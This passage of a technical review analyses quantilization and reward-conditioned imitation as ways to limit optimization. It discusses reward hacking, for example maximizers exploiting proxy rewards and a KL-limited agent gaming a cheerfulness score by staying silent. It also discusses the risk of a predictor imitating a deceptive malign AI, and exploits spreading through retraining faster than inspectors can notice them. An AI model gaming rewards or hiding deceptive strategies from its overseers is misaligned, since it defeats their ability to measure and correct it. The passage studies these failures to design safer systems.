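Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, tested a different setting, the guidance weight w, on models that generate images. Their method, AlignGraft, starts from a small image model and a copy of it that developers have trained with a reward. At each step of generation, the program takes the difference between the two small models' predictions, multiplies it by w and adds it to the prediction of a larger model that has never seen the reward. In theory, the result follows this distribution:

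Q(image) is proportional to b(image) × (trained copy's probability / small model's probability)^w

where b is the large model's distribution. The ratio in brackets stands in for the reward, so w sets the strength of exponential reweighting. Nobody asks the model for a particular score, and there is no kept fraction.

Moderate guidance worked well when a 2.5-billion-parameter model steered an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family (Stable Diffusion 3.5). On a test of whether images contain the right objects in the right places, the large model's score rose from 0.68 to 0.90 at a guidance weight of w = 2. The small trained copy scored 0.93. Xie and colleagues then varied w from 0.5 to 8. Scores for picture preference and composition had broad peaks at weights of about 2 to 4 and declined beyond that. They write in the text that all six measures follow an inverted U, but in the figure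 caption they count five and say the sixth, the accuracy of written words in the image, levels off.

They call the decline the onset of overoptimization. A likelier explanation than a simple Goodhart effect is that a high weight pushes the image into regions where the three models' predictions are no longer accurate, as Amin and colleagues found when high weights made their robots' movements too aggressive. With exact sampling, raising w would always raise the average of the reward implied by the ratio, but Xie and colleagues list two approximations in the method, one of which holds only where the models' distributions overlap. A Goodhart effect should leave the proxy rising while the true reward falls. Here the proxy itself fell, and an automatic scorer supplied every measure, in some cases the same scorer that had trained the small copy.

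This suggests that strict conditioning can fail in a second way. Even a perfect score would not prevent this failure, because the fault is in the model that carries out the request.

### Quantilizers on three simulated tasks

Carey's 2019 experiments are the only ones here that vary the kept fraction itself. Carey changed the reward in three simulated tasks so that the score given to the agent differed from the one used to evaluate it.

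| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Recorded runs | How the maximizer gamed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the goal quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | How far the ankle leans forward | Distance and time without falling | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

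Human players supplied the demonstrations for all three tasks. For each value of q, Carey ranked the runs by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to copy the actions in them. Training only on these runs is equivalent to conditioning on a high proxy reward. For comparison, Carey also trained an imitator on all the runs and a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the proxy.

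In all three tasks, the maximizers exploited the proxy and did badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. This seems inconsistent with the abstract, where Carey writes that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

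The range of q is also unclear. In describing the methods, Carey gives values from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption of the results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, and the main positive result comes from 0.01. If the caption is right, the networks with the strictest selection were trained on 1% of the data, which is about 38 runs in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. With so little data, a network may perform badly for reasons unrelated to the proxy.

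Carey points out that the results do not follow the theory. Quantilization worked best in Hopper, although Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the 1/q guarantee applies. The difference may depend on how well the proxy ranked human play. In Hopper, human runs that leaned forward also tended to move well, so the runs ranked highest by the proxy were also better by the true reward. In Mountain Car, a run can collect more proxy reward by staying on the right longer, but the true reward penalizes every extra moment. Selecting the top runs could therefore easily have selected slow ones.

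The experiments suggest that staying close to human demonstrations prevents the gross exploitation that a maximizer finds, and that imitation alone prevents most of it. They give little evidence that an intermediate q is better than imitation, but with five training runs per setting, small networks and few demonstrations, they are too weak to rule this out.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied the target given to a reward-conditioned language model and separately measured the true quality of its answers. Chen and colleagues varied the target return of their Decision Transformer, but they judged the results by the same game points they had used as labels, so the proxy and the true reward were the same. In a 2022 footnote, Gao and colleagues suggested the missing experiment, which would condition a Decision Transformer on each proxy score in turn and measure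 the gold score it achieves.

The data from the later studies would make this experiment fairly easy to run. A researcher could use a proxy to label the 600 answers to each of Aouad and colleagues' 1,000 prompts, train a predictor on the labelled answers, then ask it for answers in the top half, the top 10%, the top 1% and so on. The 70-billion-parameter gold model would then score the predictor's answers.

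Interpreting the first curve would require a second, which needs no training. For each test prompt, the researcher would keep the top fraction q of the 8,192 existing answers by proxy score and average their gold scores, which gives the result a true quantilizer would achieve. Any decline in this second curve comes from the proxy. If the two curves differ, the cause is the predictor, which either does not follow the request or responds to a rare request with behaviour that the data do not contain.

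## Whether the predictor can be trusted under rare conditions

The 1/q limit compares a conditioned model with the base distribution, but in practice a trained network has to approximate both. It may produce a different result from the one requested, or respond to a rare request with behaviour that the people in its data never showed. Both errors matter more as the request gets stricter, because the network had few examples of rare results to learn from.

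### Requested and achieved returns

Return-conditioned models often miss their targets. In *Double Check My Desired Return*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a Decision Transformer a wide range of target returns on a simulated one-legged robot. The achieved return stayed close to the target where the data held many runs with similar returns, but diverged from it where such runs were scarce and where the target exceeded the best return in the data.

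Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, measured how far the returns models achieved were from the returns requested, using nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots. They varied the target across the benchmark's range of returns, ran the model 30 times at each target and calculated the root-mean-square gap between target and result, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The Decision Transformer missed by 21.4 points on average, and on a running robot called HalfCheetah it hardly responded to the target. Two newer methods, which also push the model towards actions with a high estimated value, missed by 34.2 and 32.8 points. Yang and Zhang explain that this push often acts regardless of the requested return.

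For safety, the direction in which a model misses the requested return matters more than the size of the miss. A model that ignores the request is just less useful, but one that aims for high returns when the user requested a moderate one applies optimization pressure the user didn't ask for.

A designer can test for this using only the returns. If the request really keeps the best 10% of behaviour, no result should become more than ten times as common as it was in the data. Suppose one recorded run in 1,000 reached some very high return, and the conditioned model reaches it in 5% of its runs. Those runs are now 50 times as common, which exceeds the limit of 10. Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a harmful run and a harmless one can have the same return.

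Pei and colleagues, like Yang and Zhang, address the misses by adding a second estimate of how good each action is. Pei and colleagues' model samples many returns close to the target, proposes an action for each, and takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the target. This check cut the average miss from 26.2 to 16.2 on HalfCheetah, from 12.9 to 10.4 on the one-legged Hopper, and from 28.6 to 12.0 on a two-legged walker. Low targets were still hard to hit. In a maze task, requests for 10, 40 and 80 produced 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

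Yang and Zhang instead change the training, shifting the requested return up or down at random and penalizing the model whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or a lower request to one with a higher estimated value. The penalty depends only on the order of the estimated values, because estimates learned from a fixed dataset are often too high or too low. The average gap between requested and achieved return fell to 9.0 points, although an earlier method did better on two of the three Hopper datasets.

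Tracking target returns more closely does not necessarily give a better safety guarantee. Choosing one action from N candidates can make an action up to N times as likely as it would be if the choice were random, and Pei and colleagues tested values of N up to 300. After they removed the top runs from the data, their model still reached some targets above the best remaining return. If none of 1,000 recorded runs reached a certain return, its true frequency is probably below 0.3%, so a model that reaches it every time has probably multiplied that frequency by more than 300.

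Extreme requests are worse still. When the target exceeds anything achievable, Pei and colleagues' rule picks the candidate with the highest estimated value. Yang and Zhang prove something similar for their method, showing under idealized assumptions that the model chooses the action with the highest estimated value as the requested return grows without limit. They present this as a strength because the model no longer behaves erratically when somebody enters an absurdly high number. That is fair if the reward is right, but if the reward is a flawed proxy, the model now maximizes that proxy instead of imitating erratically. So the user still has to ask for a range that a known share of recorded runs reached, however well the model tracks its targets.

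Pei and colleagues do have one encouraging result for moderate requests. They trained on data from a cautious simulated clinician in EpiCare, a simulator of medical treatment, and set the target at 0.4 and then at 0.8 of the highest return in the data. They measured both clinical return and the number of adverse events.

| Target | Clinical return, compared with plain imitation | Adverse events, compared with plain imitation |
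|---|---|---|
| 0.4 of the highest return | 22% higher | 52% fewer |
| 0.8 of the highest return | 65% higher | 40% fewer |

The higher target raised the return by about 35% and adverse events by about 25% compared with the lower one. The moderate policy did the least harm of the three. The test used only two targets and ran in a simulator. Much of the difference between targets also came from the value check, since a Decision Transformer without it hardly changed its treatment when the target changed.

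### Who would have produced such a result

Asking for a better result can also change whom the predictor imitates. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn gives the example of a text model that continues a description of a good person's plan for some task. With no further condition, it imitates a typical good person. If the prompt adds "extremely capable", it may imitate a leading biologist.

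If the user then draws many plans and keeps only the best, that plan may come from an imitation of a biologist more capable than any likely to exist, a real biologist on the best day of their career, or a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist. Jermyn worries about the human cases too, because very capable people can invent things with terrible side effects. But the record of ordinary human behaviour is least informative about the AI.

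Selection also requires twice as many drafts each time q is halved. A commenter suggested training a student model on the filtered drafts so that the selection would be done only once, but this would not change which authors the strict condition selects.

A quantilizer is still safer than a maximizer, which would use the deceptive AI's draft whenever that draft scored highest. But this is a poor reason to condition a predictor that can already do the task. Marks proposed asking only for fairly good research and letting retraining raise the standard over time, though the problem would then arise during retraining.

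*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops the worry into a general account of how strict a request should be. It treats a powerful language model as a predictor of the world that produced its text. How the predictor continues a piece of text depends on which situations could have led to it and how likely each one is. For example, an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 was almost certainly played by exceptional people, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer.

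Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of one in 100,000 that a hidden, malign AI is the source of documents like the one the user wants. Suppose also that such an AI would meet any request, while people meet the request less often as it becomes stricter.

| Share of human-written documents that meet the request | Chance that the predictor imitates the malign AI |
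|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 91% |

The 1/q limit holds in every row. The problem is the starting figure of one in 100,000, which is the predictor's own estimate rather than a frequency in the data. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the training data need not contain a single document by such an AI. The predictor only has to represent the possibility that such an AI exists. So a designer could inspect every training document, find no harm, and still not know the figure.

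The table also contains a "floor". Once a request is less probable than the existence of the AI, the AI becomes the likelier explanation. Extra conditions may not help. For example, the user might add news reports that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories, so that nobody could have built a powerful AI in the meantime. But this also makes the human explanation less likely. And since the user can condition only on text about an event, not on the event itself, an AI that already existed could have faked the reports.

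A small test by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a prompt can select documents that claim success without achieving it. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there is no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, a research group, it announced a full solution but followed it with generalities.

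They advise asking for less. A user could list conditions from most to least probable, test how much the output improves at each step, and stop when it no longer improves. Asking for more after that adds risk without improving the output, because the model is already doing as well as it can. They think careful conditioning might safely reach the level of the best conceivable human or group of humans, and should not go beyond it.

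This rule is useful because it sets an upper limit on strictness without requiring us to know the hidden cost, but it doesn't show that the steps below the limit are safe. It also relies on measuring improvement, and a deceptive AI's work would look excellent. If research designed to impress scores as well as good research, the output will appear to improve exactly when the predictor switches from imitating a person to imitating an AI.

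The importance of the argument depends on the training data. A laundry robot's training set contains runs from known robots and operators, so a request for the best tenth of runs can hardly select an unknown author. With text from the whole internet, the predictor always has to infer the author. Hubinger and colleagues are also unsure how well their account of a pure predictor applies to models that developers have trained further on human ratings.

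An ordinary prompt is a condition too, and Carey's way of counting its improbability towards q makes every long prompt look alarming. Bayes' rule gives a more precise figure for how much a prompt raises the chance of a harmful kind of behaviour:

boost = P(prompt, given the harmful behaviour) / P(prompt)

The boost can never exceed 1/P(prompt), which is Carey's worst case, and it is usually far smaller. A 20-word complaint about a lost parcel is improbable whoever answers it, so its boost is close to 1. A prompt that promises a result no human has achieved may have a large boost even though it is short. The risk therefore comes from words that fit a dangerous author better than an ordinary one. Calculating the boost requires a model of how dangerous authors write, so the concept helps a designer choose between prompts but does not show that any of them is safe.

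### Close to the imitator, far from the people

The worries about authorship depend on a particular picture of language models, but a more general problem arises whenever a learned imitator is used in place of the people it learned from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for agents that maximize reward under a limit on their KL divergence from an imitator. Its argument starts from the fact that the KL divergence between two distributions depends on their order.

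Training an imitator reduces KL(people‖imitator), which is large when the imitator gives a low probability to something people do, but barely rises when it gives a small probability to something people never do. For safety, the designer wants a low KL(agent‖people), which is infinite if the agent ever does something people never would. Suppose people never take some action, the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(people‖imitator) is 0.005 and KL(agent‖imitator) is zero, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite.

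If KL(people‖imitator) is K nats for a whole answer, the imitator can put up to 1 − e^(−K) of its probability on answers that nobody in the data would give. With K at 0.01, that is about 1%, and if those answers also score best, a request for the top 1% returns almost nothing else. Errors add up over an answer, so 0.001 nats per token becomes 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, which allows up to 39% of answers to be inhuman. Real errors are surely not so concentrated, but a low training loss can't rule that out. A designer who wants to use the 1/q limit therefore has to find k, the average hidden cost, for the imitator's own output and not just for the people's.

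More data helps if the situation is familiar. Suppose an imitator starts with a uniform prior over how often people take some action, and then gets data in which they decline it 1,000 times. By a standard Bayesian estimate, the chance that they take it next time is one in 1,002. After a million refusals, the estimate falls to about one in a million.

Cohen and colleagues prove that data need not improve an imitator's predictions in a new situation. Their imitator is Bayesian and predicts with a weighted average of hypotheses about how people behave. Each hypothesis is written as a computer program, and shorter programs start with more weight. The proof compares the hypothesis "people behave as they always have until event E, and then do whatever earns the most reward" with the same hypothesis without the final clause.

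- The extra clause makes the program longer by some number of bits, D. This covers a description of the event, a description of the reward, one further number and a small constant.
- The hypothesis with the clause therefore starts with at least 2^(−D) times the weight of the one without it.
- As long as E has never happened, both make exactly the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio.
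- When E does happen, at least a share 2^(−D) of the imitator's prediction is for reward-seeking behaviour.

Once E, a simple event that has never happened before, occurs, an agent can switch to near-perfect reward-seeking with a KL divergence of at most D × ln 2 nats. This bound has no term for the amount of training data or the good character of the people. If D were 30 bits, a KL limit of 21 nats over the agent's whole life would allow the switch. A larger dataset leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, which makes E longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

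The result is much less worrying for moderate conditioning than for a KL limit, at least for a single decision. With D at 30, the reward-seeking behaviour has a probability of about one in a billion, and asking for the top 10% can raise that at most tenfold, to one in 100 million. A KL limit of 2.30 nats, which is the divergence of a 10% quantilizer, would allow the behaviour in about 13% of decisions. The protection comes from the cap on the increase, so it disappears if the user asks for a one-in-a-billion outcome.

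Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played the teacher in a conversation with Mixtral as the student, and it earned reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be cheerful. Mixtral was also the base model, and the network's design limited the agent to a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its 20 nats early to start the pattern of silence, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The agent also learned to leave out blank lines to fit more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy less reliably.

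Under a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always behave a certain way only if the base model would do so at least once in about 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded teachers would keep silent after a student says, "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the base model. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Longer conversations under the same total budget did not make silence less frequent. At 20 nats they made it more frequent, because a larger part of the conversation came after the agent switched to silence.

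The experiment is suggestive, but nobody measured how often silent teachers appear in Mixtral's training data. Text from the web includes damaged transcripts and empty templates, so some of the silence may be a faithful imitation of bad records. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, so they did not confirm the step in their theory that links high reward to short programs. They ran only a handful of agents and discarded one that had learned too little. A quantilizer would have limited the effect of the same fault. If silent conversations made up one in 22,000 of Mixtral's samples, asking for the top 10% would produce them at most once in 2,200.

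### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps every hypothesis that is reasonably plausible given the data, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of those hypotheses gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

Suppose three hypotheses about the help desk's staff remain plausible.

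| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote repair | 60% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Replacement | 38% | 45% | 49% | 38% |
| False refund | 2% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 12% |

If one of the three descriptions of the staff is true, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the staff do. Cohen and colleagues prove that any agent within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the staff.

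The same inequality restores the quantilizer's guarantee that no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the staff. Among the actions that meet its condition, an agent could choose each with its pessimistic probability divided by q, and ask for help the rest of the time. If only replacements and refunds met the condition and q were 40%, the agent would send a replacement 95% of the time, ask for help 5% of the time and never promise the false refund.

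The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the threshold for "plausible" is low enough to keep it there. The agent's requests for help become rare over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite however long the agent runs. But nobody can compute the ideal version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they don't recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible hypothesis.

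*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm of this kind. The user supplies k models and assumes that s of them are safe, without specifying which. In each round, the algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that answer, divided by the average of all k. If it accepts no answer in R rounds, it returns nothing.

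In any one round, the chance of producing a particular answer is the average of its s lowest probabilities. Over R rounds, a harmful answer is therefore at most R times as likely as under the average of the s safest models. R limits this increase in risk, as 1/q does for a quantilizer. Applied to the three hypotheses above with s = 1 and five rounds, the procedure would return no answer about once in 40,000 attempts and would never promise the false refund. But models that learned from the same web pages may share mistakes, in which case their agreement is no evidence that people would do the same.

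Another approach is to train the imitator to make KL(imitator‖people) small, which is the direction that matters for safety. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies how much data this takes when an expert reveals the probability of every possible action, and when the expert shows only the action they chose. Learning from choices alone requires a stronger assumption about how far the probabilities of whole runs can differ. A large AI model can reveal its probabilities to a smaller one, but a human teacher cannot. Neither kind of expert gives feedback about situations the learner never visits, which are the situations that Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about.

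Even a perfect pessimistic imitator would limit what the agent can do. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until somebody wants the AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that rewards generalize further than behaviour, since a person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if some of the steps are unlike anything they would have tried. This is a fair argument for judging results instead of steps, which a request for a good result also does. But the argument assumes that the reward still measures what it should in situations nobody has seen, where the pessimistic imitator would ask for help. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for performance that is somewhat better than human and avoids catastrophe.

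## Many decisions and repeated retraining

The 1/q limit applies to a single choice, but an agent at a help desk or in a warehouse makes thousands. Developers may also retrain a model on its own output, then ask the new model for better results again. Both kinds of repetition can make a mild setting severe.

### Harms that need several choices

Suppose a 10% quantilizer answers 1,000 separate complaints. The average hidden cost per reply was 0.15 in the archive and is 1.5 for the quantilizer, so the expected totals are 150 and 1,500. The ratio stays at 10 for any number of complaints, as long as one reply doesn't change which situations come next.

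The ratio can exceed 10 when a harm needs several choices together. Suppose a fraudster calls a help desk three times, and the fraud works only if the help desk skips the identity check on every call. Staff skip it 1% of the time, independently, so the fraud works once in a million attempts. Customers dislike the check, so skipping it scores well, and a 10% quantilizer may skip it on up to 10% of calls. The fraud then works up to once in 1,000 attempts, or 10³ times as often. With T choices, the factor is up to (1/q)^T.

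The boosts from conditioning can compound when a robot receives a "positive" label at every step. If 40% of behaviour earns the label in each situation, a particular series of 20 choices can become 2.5²⁰, or about 90 million, times more likely. The boosts do not compound this way in a language model that conditions on the quality of the finished answer, because those at successive tokens cancel.

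### Quantilizing a whole plan

A designer can get the same protection in other settings by treating the whole series of choices as one action. If the agent samples from the best 10% of complete plans, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as before, and the fraud works at most once in 100,000 attempts.

The drawback is a smaller gain. Suppose there are ten independent choices, each with normally distributed scores, and the designer wants a high total. The total gain is measured in standard deviations of a single choice.

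| Method | Average total gain | Largest boost for a whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% at every choice | 17.5 | 10 billion |
| Top 10% of whole plans | 5.5 | 10 |
| Top 79% at every choice | 3.6 | 10 |
| Top 1 in 26 million of whole plans | 17.5 | 26 million |

Good and bad luck average out over a long plan, so the best tenth of plans are only slightly better than usual at each step. With 100 choices, selecting the best tenth of plans gains 0.18 standard deviations per choice, compared with 1.75 from selecting the best tenth at every choice. The designer can recover the larger gain by making q tiny, but the guarantee weakens accordingly. This trade-off is one reason to expect Taylor's finding, reported by MIRI, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

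Carey's theory uses the whole-plan approach. Each "action" is a complete policy, scored by its return over a whole episode. At the help desk, this could mean picking one employee at random from the best-scoring tenth and copying that person throughout the job. The limit then holds even when luck affects the score, because the agent makes its random choice before any luck occurs. But Carey's networks copied the individual actions in the best runs, which can break the limit when luck matters, as the two-resets example showed.

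### Limiting how often the agent reaches each state

The theorist Vanessa Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, completed a version of quantilization for connected decisions. The setting is a task with a finite number of states, where the designer knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Every state has a known reward and an unknown penalty that is never negative. The designer knows only that the average penalty is at most η when a trusted reference policy acts. A *quantilal* policy has the best guaranteed result:

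guaranteed true reward = average proxy reward − η × largest boost

The boost here is how many times more often the policy visits a state than the reference policy does, with later visits counting for less. For a single decision, the objective is the familiar "average proxy reward minus k/q". For connected decisions, the best policy is no longer a sample from a top fraction, because an agent cannot reach every mixture of states. Kosoy proved that an algorithm can still find the best policy exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

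The same kind of limit can reduce data loss in the reset example, where the conditioned agent wiped the customer's data in 26.9% of jobs. If the designer limits every state's boost to 1/q, or about 10.3, the best policy tries a reset at the first chance and, if that fails, tries another only about one time in ten. It wipes the data in 5.1% of jobs and fixes the fault in 52.6%, down from 63.5%.

However, the designer has to know how the world responds to each action and how often the reference policy reaches each state. A harm that needs three lapses also counts only if the state records the earlier ones. Recording everything makes the number of states grow very quickly, so a polynomial-time method is less practical than it sounds.

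### Choosing once and staying there

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that limits its optimization by making one random choice and sticking to it. The agent sees a reward between 0 and 1 in each state, but the reward is false in a share s of the states. A cleaning robot, for example, might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

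The agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. The analysis assumes that the agent can reach and remain in any state, and that good states are plentiful: at least half have a reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. At least 1 − δ of the states therefore qualify, and the chance of picking a false one is at most s/(1 − δ). Even if false states are worth nothing, the average true reward is at least:

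δ × (1 − s/(1 − δ))

This is highest at δ = 1 − √s, where the average loss per step, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards, is at most:

1 − (1 − √s)²

If 0.1% of the states are false, the threshold is 0.968, the chance of choosing a false state is at most 3.2%, and the loss is at most about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues also constructed cases that meet the same assumptions, in which a reward maximizer and an agent that reasons about which rewards are probably false both lose nearly everything. The second agent fails because it has no evidence to tell true rewards from false ones.

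The guarantee covers only the long-run average. The agent has up to a 3.2% chance of staying in a false state forever. If it chose again 100 times, its expected loss would be no higher, but it could have a 96% chance of entering a false state at least once. Staying in one state is therefore better when a single visit to a false state does lasting harm. But the agent has already visited every state while exploring, so the bound doesn't protect against such harm.

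What the agent randomizes over also matters. In one of their examples, one action leads to an honest state worth almost 1, and every other action leads to the same false state. An agent that adds randomness to its actions nearly always ends up in the false state, while one that chooses at random between the two states ends up there half the time. Sampling from high-scoring policies can fail in the same way, because many policies may collect their reward from the same false state. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that samples among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states, but it must estimate the value of every possible policy, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

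This limits the case for quantilizing whole plans. If everyone in the best-scoring tenth of the help desk's staff got their ratings by making false promises, copying one of them at random is no safer than copying any particular one.

### Training on the model's own output

A predictor that imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* considers how a model might pass this limit while keeping the safety of imitation. In the scheme Marks describes, a model first learns from human behaviour, then acts and learns from its own runs as they are added to the training data. The user keeps asking for 95th-percentile performance, and that level rises as the model improves.

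To see what repeated selection does, suppose that the scoring rule never changes, the model fits its data exactly, and each round trains only on the previous round's output. After one request for the top fraction q, every action that remains has probability:

b₁(a) = b(a)/q

The next round treats b₁ as its base distribution and keeps the top fraction q of that:

b₂(a) = b₁(a)/q = b(a)/q²

After two rounds, the remaining actions are the best q² of the original behaviour. After k rounds they are the best q^k, and each is 1/q^k times as likely as it was at the start. Five rounds at 10% therefore select the best one in 100,000, and the limit on hidden harm rises to 100,000 times the ordinary level, compared with ten times after one round.

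At the help desk, keeping the top 20% was the best one-off setting. Repeating it quickly undoes the benefit.

| Round | Share of the archive still in use | False promises | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.5% | 5.48 | 5.33 |
| 1 | 20% | 2.5% | 8.40 | 7.65 |
| 2 | 4% | 12.5% | 9.50 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 25% | 10.00 | 2.50 |

Retraining also makes severe selection possible with far fewer draws. Filtering for the best one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 draws for each accepted answer, while each round at 10% takes about ten draws for each example kept. Each round also conditions the model on results no rarer than one in ten of the runs it was just trained on. This avoids much of the danger of conditioning on results that were very rare in the training data, but it does not fix a flawed score.

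If the user instead sets a fixed target, such as a score of at least 8 in every round, all the behaviour meets the condition after the first round, and later rounds change nothing. The percentile target that Marks prefers has no such stopping point.

In this idealized version, the model only concentrates on actions that were already in the data, so it can never do better than the best of them. To do better, the network has to depart from its data and produce new behaviour. Marks notes that a model that fits its data less well explores more and may improve faster, but it also does more things that a person would not have tried, which the 1/q^k limit does not cover.

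### Keeping half of the data original

As one safeguard, Marks suggests always taking a fixed proportion of the training data, such as 50%, from the original human runs. This keeps ordinary behaviour in the data, but the user still asks for the most successful runs in the mixture, and most of those may eventually be generated.

Let f be the original share of the data, and suppose that the latest output always supplies the rest. For an exploit that gets the highest score, the share in the next output is:

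(f × share in human data + (1 − f) × share in last output)/q

up to a maximum of 100%. With f = 50% and q = 5%, the second term alone multiplies the exploit by ten each round. The table follows an exploit that appears in one human run in 10,000.

| Round | Exploit's share of output, no original data kept | Half original | 97.5% original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.1% | 0.30% |
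| 3 | 80% | 21% | 0.34% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.37% |

By the fourth round, the exploit makes up all of the new output and therefore half of the next training set. The safeguard has reduced the increase per round from twentyfold to tenfold. It still has some value, because the human runs remain available if somebody later discovers the exploit and corrects the score.

The safeguard limits the exploit's frequency only if the generated share of the data is smaller than q. With 97.5% original data and q = 5%, the exploit never exceeds 39 times its original frequency, or 0.39%. The process converges to the best 2.6% of human behaviour, which a user could have requested once without any retraining. So a mixture with enough original data to preserve the guarantee also prevents most of the improvement that retraining was supposed to produce.

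### Whether people would notice in time

Marks's main argument for the scheme is that it may change behaviour slowly. If the model discovers a deceptive strategy that earns a very high reward, the strategy will still look unusual compared with the rest of the data, and the model may take many rounds to treat it as normal. Meanwhile, people could see the early, hesitant attempts and give them low scores. The developers might also be able to tune how fast behaviour changes.

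The table supports part of this. With half the data original, an inspector who reads 100 outputs per round has an 18% chance of seeing the exploit in the first round and an 88% chance in the second, when it makes up only 2.1% of the output. Someone who asked at once for the best one in 100,000 would get only the exploit, with no warning. The user can also slow the exploit's growth by asking for the top half instead of the top 5%. Its share then grows by only one in 10,000 per round, again with half the data original.

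But an inspector has to recognise the exploit, and the damage from a false promise may appear only after the model has been retrained several more times. Even a "slow" spread can be fast, since at a 5% setting the exploit goes from a fifth of the output to all of it in one round.

Marks presents the argument as a sketch and lists several objections to it:

- Unfamiliar inputs might produce unfamiliar behaviour even before any retraining. As weak evidence against this, Marks points out that image and text models given gibberish still produced normal-looking output.
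- A small change inside the model might have strange effects. If a model imitates people by planning three steps ahead, learning to plan four steps ahead could make it act in ways people don't expect.
- Deception may differ only slightly from honest behaviour in terms of action probabilities, in which case it could appear suddenly.
- Nothing in the scheme rules out a model that has hidden goals of its own.

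The scheme also requires people who can demonstrate a safe way to do the task, even if they do it badly. Marks thinks this is plausible for tending a kitchen or running a company, but doubtful for managing a smart power grid.

Several of Marks's proposed experiments would measure the speed directly. In one, an agent learns to water tomatoes from people who do it properly, but it could also make every tomato look watered by putting a bucket on its head. The researcher would then retrain the agent on its own runs and record whether it uses the bucket only briefly at first or for whole episodes right away. Another would train a summarizer against a fixed reward model and measure how quickly it starts producing summaries that people dislike.

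### From conditioning to reinforcement learning

Retraining removes the apparent difference between imitating success and maximizing it. Russo compares success conditioning with REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a network in whatever direction raises its success rate fastest. For a model that has just generated its own data, he proves that:

one training step towards imitating the successes = (1/success rate) × one REINFORCE step

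Suppose that 1% of runs succeed. REINFORCE averages over all runs, and the failures contribute nothing. Success conditioning averages over only the successes, so its gradient points in the same direction but is 100 times as large. Dividing the step size by 100 cancels the difference.

The algorithms differ in how long they train on each batch. If the developer generates new runs after every step, success conditioning is REINFORCE. If the developer instead keeps training on the same successful runs, the network moves towards the success-conditioned policy of the model that produced them, and then stops. Generating and labelling runs often takes far more resources than extra training steps, so there is a practical reason to reuse them. How mild conditioning is therefore depends on how far the process runs, because the same update becomes ordinary reinforcement learning if the developer generates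 new runs often enough.

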